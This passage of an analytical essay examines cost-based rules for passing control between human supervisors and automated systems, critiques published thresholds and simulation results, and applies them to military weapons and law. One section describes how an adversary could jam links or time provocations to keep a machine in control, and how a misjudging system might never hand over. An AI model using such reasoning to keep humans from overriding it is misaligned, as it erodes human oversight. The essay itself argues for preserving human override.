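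The planning model was sometimes unnecessary. The agents held auctions to choose speakers for research meetings, and conditions varied so little between auctions that three lines of code could replace the model. The code left the choice with the human leader for a while, then made the choice itself. In the three auctions the team compared, the code would have closed the bidding at nearly the same time as the model.

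### The cost of taking over

Friday transferred one decision at a time, whereas the supervisor of an aircraft continually chooses who should fly it. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, August 2026) offers a different model for this.

At each moment, either the human or the machine has control. Both act to minimise the same total penalty, which includes penalties for task errors and for each attempt to change control. When the human has control, it passes to the machine only if both agree. When the machine has control, they can agree to pass it to the human, or the human can try to take it alone, which succeeds with probability *p*.

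Let *D* be the expected cost saved by human control from now on. The human's effort in taking over costs *h*, which might stand for lost attention or the risk of a clumsy transition, and the machine's part in a handoff costs *a*. If the future costs *V*_H under human control and *V*_A under machine control, then *D* = *V*_A − *V*_H. A lone override has an expected cost of

*h* + *p* × *V*_H + (1 − *p*) × *V*_A

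Subtracting *V*_A, the cost of leaving the machine alone, gives *h* − *pD*. The same subtraction for every combination of actions gives this table:

| Human | Machine | Who has control next | Cost compared with leaving the machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Does nothing | Machine | 0 |
| Does nothing | Asks to hand over | Machine | *a* |
| Tries to take over | Does nothing | Human with probability *p*, otherwise machine | *h* − *pD* |
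| Tries to take over | Asks to hand over | Human | *h* + *a* − *D* |

The second row is never best, because the machine pays for a request that the human ignores. Comparing the other three gives the thresholds:

- A lone override beats leaving the machine alone when *D* > *h*/*p*.
- A joint handoff beats leaving the machine alone when *D* > *h* + *a*.
- A joint handoff beats a lone override when *D* > *a*/(1 − *p*).

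Let *h* = 2 and *a* = 6. If *p* = 0.8, the human should override once *D* passes 2/0.8 = 2.5, and a joint handoff becomes better only when *D* passes 6/0.2 = 30. If *p* = 0.2, a lone override is never best, because it would need *D* to pass 10 and a joint handoff is already worthwhile above 8.

| *D* | Lone override, *p* = 0.8 | Lone override, *p* = 0.2 | Joint handoff | Best if *p* = 0.8 | Best if *p* = 0.2 |
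|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6 | Leave the machine alone | Leave the machine alone |
| 5 | −2 | 1 | 3 | Lone override | Leave the machine alone |
| 9 | −5.2 | 0.2 | −1 | Lone override | Joint handoff |
| 40 | −30 | −6 | −32 | Joint handoff | Joint handoff |

No lone overrides occur when *p* is below *h*/(*h* + *a*), which is 0.25 here. A human who already has control should give it up only if the machine would save more than *h* + *a* = 8. The gap between the thresholds makes control less likely to pass back and forth whenever the estimates change slightly.

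The published regions are different when *p* is low. With *p* = 0.2 in the worked example, the joint handoff seems to start at *D* = 7.5 under the theorem as printed in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), but under the paper's explanation of the theorem, the machine stays in control until *D* = 10. The table of costs supports neither figure. A handoff costs 0.2 more than leaving the machine alone at *D* = 7.8, and 1 less at *D* = 9. The error probably arises because the theorem relies on a proof in *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) that compares a joint handoff with a lone override but never with doing nothing.

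### Three meanings of *p*

Banik and Hovakimyan have explained *p* in three ways. In *Flip-Team*, it is the chance that an attempted override succeeds, which might depend on delays in the controls. In *Principled Authority Switching*, they call it override propensity, the likelihood that the human uses the authority to override. Earlier, in *Flip Co-op*, they called it the probability of human intent. They wrote that nobody can measure it directly and suggested that it reflects a mismatch between the human's goals and the machine's.

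This difference affects the result because the cost table counts *h* whether or not the override works. That makes sense if the human tries and the controls fail, but less sense if *p* describes a supervisor who may not notice the problem, since a supervisor who does nothing doesn't incur *h*. If *h* counts only when the human acts, the cost of a lone override is *p* × (*h* − *D*). The lone override is then better than leaving the machine alone whenever *D* exceeds 2, for any *p* above zero, so the rule against lone overrides at *p* = 0.2 no longer holds.

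The model also assumes that a joint handoff always succeeds. This is optimistic for a supervisor who has only a 20% chance of taking over unprompted. If the supervisor responded to 80% of requests and the team still incurred both costs on every request, the threshold for a handoff would rise from 8 to 10. A handoff also takes time, and messages can get lost.

### A simulated quadrotor

In *Principled Authority Switching*, Banik and Hovakimyan test the rule on a simulated small four-rotor drone that has to descend to a target altitude. The simulation covers three seconds in 30 steps. The simulated human corrects errors quickly but incurs a high penalty, while the autopilot is slower and incurs a lower one. A takeover adds a penalty of 0.3 for the human and 0.2 for the autopilot, so lone overrides can be worthwhile only when *p* is at least 0.6. Banik and Hovakimyan set *p* at 0.3 for the first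 nine steps, 0.7 for the next 13 and 0.4 for the rest.

The paper compares Flip-Team with three baselines over 1,000 simulated descents. One baseline, the performance threshold, gives the human control when the tracking error passes a fixed limit and returns it to the machine when the error falls below that limit.

| Strategy | Average total cost | Average number of switches | Time under human control |
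|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always autonomous | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Performance threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

The rule in *Flip-Team* has a cost 6% lower than constant human control and 11% lower than constant autonomy. The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, but these figures contradict its own results. In the paper's simulation of a car keeping to its lane, the rule's worst-case cost was only about 1% lower than that of constant human control.

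Even these gains are weak evidence, partly because no real person took part in the test. Flip-Team is given the exact value of *p* and chooses actions to minimise the same quantity that the test measures. Never switching is one of its options, so it should hardly ever do worse than a strategy that never switches. The paper also describes the simulated human attempting lone overrides in the early phase, when *p* was apparently 0.3, although the paper's own threshold rules this out.

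The poor result for the performance threshold is more informative, because an engineer might build a rule that reacts to visible errors first. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested a more careful version with human operators. Their software compared the robot's progress with an expert planner's path and could switch between manual and autonomous driving. It helped in a simulated arena. When 12 people searched a real building by robot, they took 328 seconds on average when only the operator could switch and 350 seconds when the software could switch too, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The trouble arose because some operators left the planned path to look at a hazard sign more closely, the software classified this as poor performance, and operator and software competed for control. A scout who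 slows down to look at something odd could trigger the same kind of rule.

### Who sets the price of a death?

A military version of either model would need one value for a wrongful death and another for a lost ship. Suppose a captain could take over from a gun in automatic mode, and the override was certain to work. Human control would lower the chance of shooting down an airliner with 200 people aboard by one in 1,000, saving 0.2 lives on average. But the takeover would take a few seconds, raising the chance of losing the ship and its crew of 300 by one in 2,000, for an average loss of 0.15 lives.

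If every life counts equally, the captain should take over, because 0.2 is more than 0.15. If the navy counts each sailor as 1.5 civilians, the expected loss from the takeover rises from 0.15 to 0.225, which is more than 0.2, so the gun stays in automatic. The probabilities and the formula are the same in both cases, so whoever chose the weight effectively decided which mode the gun would be in.

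That person should have the authority to make such a choice, and would presumably be a senior commander with legal advice, not the engineer who tuned the software. The rule would then be a prior judgement, with the usual difficulty that someone made it long before the situation arose.

Commanders could at least test how much their choice of weights matters. Scerri and colleagues varied the weights in the meeting model and counted how often the recommended actions changed. Small changes around the settings in use made little difference, but elsewhere, especially in the value of holding a meeting without the user, they changed the agent's behaviour sharply. A navy could run the same test. If the gun's mode changes within the range of weights that reasonable officers might choose, the main problem is the officers' disagreement, which a precise threshold would hide.

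Flip-Team's fast formulas also work only if the penalty for an error grows with the square of its size. This suits an aircraft flying two metres too high but describes missile defence poorly, because a missile that misses by ten metres may do almost no damage and one that hits may destroy the ship. The general version of the model allows other kinds of penalty but takes far more computing.

### Measuring *p* under fire

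*Principled Authority Switching* proposes estimating *p* from experience. The software counts the occasions when the machine had control and didn't ask for a handoff, and works out the share in which the human overrode it.

The estimate divides overrides by all engagements, so it doesn't measure how likely a supervisor is to take over when they should. Suppose a crew watches an automatic gun through 100 engagements, five of which call for an override, and the crew overrides in four of those five and in no others. By the stricter definition, the crew's override propensity is 4/5, or 0.8. The estimate would be 4/100, or 0.04, far below the worked example's threshold of 0.25, so the software would classify the crew as unreliable. A crew that made 50 needless overrides and missed all five necessary ones would score 0.5 and be classified as reliable.

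Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting the human when *p* is low and building the human's trust in the machine when *p* is consistently high, since the human may then be intervening too much. Either response could be a mistake, because a supervisor may be right to override a good system only rarely and is certainly right to override a bad one often.

To measure *p*, a navy would have to know which engagements called for an override. It could plant such cases in exercises, but the sample would be small. If a crew overrode in eight of ten planted cases, the 95% confidence interval for *p* would run from about 0.44 to 0.97, and the override threshold in the worked example could lie between about 2.1 and 4.5. This uncertainty matters less if a dependable joint handoff is available, because the crew should then take control once *D* passes 8, whatever *p* is. A larger worry is that people who know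 they are in an exercise may behave differently from people under attack, who may be exhausted or frightened. There is too little evidence on real operators to correct for this difference.

As a supervisor tires, *p* falls and the rule leaves the machine in control for longer. That may reduce expected loss, but it also reduces human authority without anyone having decided to. A commander who wants live override would instead treat the fall in *p* as a reason to relieve the supervisor or put the weapon in consent mode.

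### How an enemy could use the rule

Flip-Team grew out of models of hostile takeover such as FlipIt, in which an attacker secretly seizes control of a resource and a defender takes it back. Banik and Hovakimyan turned the two opponents into partners with the same goal. That is reasonable for a pilot and an autopilot, but in a war the enemy is also trying to influence the transfer of control.

An enemy who jams the link lowers *p*, taken here as the chance that an override works. When *p* is near zero, lone overrides are no longer worthwhile, and a joint handoff needs the same link, so the machine keeps control by default. The enemy may want this if the machine is easier to fool than the human.

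The enemy could also send ambiguous objects towards a ship to push *D* above 2.5 repeatedly. With *h* = 2, twenty needless takeovers would add up to a penalty of 40, and the crew would be more tired when a real missile came. An enemy who knew the threshold could instead keep each provocation just below it, so that the crew never took over. A minimum time between switches would limit the first tactic but might delay a necessary takeover.

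A more basic problem, which can arise without an enemy, is that the software has to estimate *D* and will estimate it badly if it has confidently misidentified a target. If it takes an airliner for a missile, it may calculate that human control would save only 1 when the true figure is 100, and so never trigger a handoff. The Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 met all the system's criteria for a hostile missile, so a rule based on the system's own assessment would probably have left control where it was. An estimate of *D* from separate sensors would help, but a human who can see that something is wrong must still be able to override the system even when the rule doesn't call for a handoff, because otherwise the rule would fail in the cases where people need an override most.

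### May authority follow expected cost?

International humanitarian law doesn't seem to forbid a cost-based rule for steering an aircraft or pointing a camera. Both models are mainly about control, not command. A commander who approves such a rule can stay in command while the autopilot and the pilot take turns flying, and remains responsible for approving it.

Decisions to attack are different because the law doesn't let an army weigh the effort of interrupting a supervisor against the duty to cancel an unlawful attack. The law does weigh some things, such as civilian harm against military advantage, but an attack on soldiers who have surrendered is prohibited however small *D* is. US policy adds a practical obstacle, because a weapon that a rule allowed to start choosing targets partway through a mission would probably count as autonomous under Directive 3000.09 and need senior review,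 even if a person chose the targets most of the time.

Any finite penalty for unlawful acts can be outweighed, however large it is. If an unauthorised strike carries a penalty of 1,000 and holding fire carries a 50% chance of losing a ship valued at 3,000, the rule favours striking, because the expected loss from holding fire is 1,500.

Scerri and colleagues dealt with this by letting users forbid actions outright. One user could stop Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and another could require it to ask before acting in the last five minutes. The software then looked for the best remaining strategy, avoiding any step that could later lead to a forbidden situation. In one version of the meeting model, ten such constraints removed 1,180 of the 2,760 situations, so the software found its strategy faster.

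In *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) write the requirements in temporal logic, partly because rewards and costs can't express all such requirements. Their method looks for behaviour that meets the requirements with at least a chosen probability while staying as close as possible to what the human commanded. One test case is an uncrewed aircraft that has to patrol several regions and keep away from enemy aircraft.

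A requirement that holds with probability 0.99 may fail in one mission out of 100, which is a problem for weapons, and the accuracy of that figure depends on the accuracy of the model of the world used to calculate it. The method also blends the human's commands with the software's, so the aircraft may do something that neither commanded. This may be fine for avoiding a collision, but after a strike it would be hard to say whose decision it was.

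An army could combine hard limits with costs by first ruling out everything the law or the commander's order forbids, then comparing the costs of the remaining options. If the order requires an officer to approve each strike, the army could use the cost comparison to decide whether a pilot or the software flies the drone to the target area, but not to authorise the strike.
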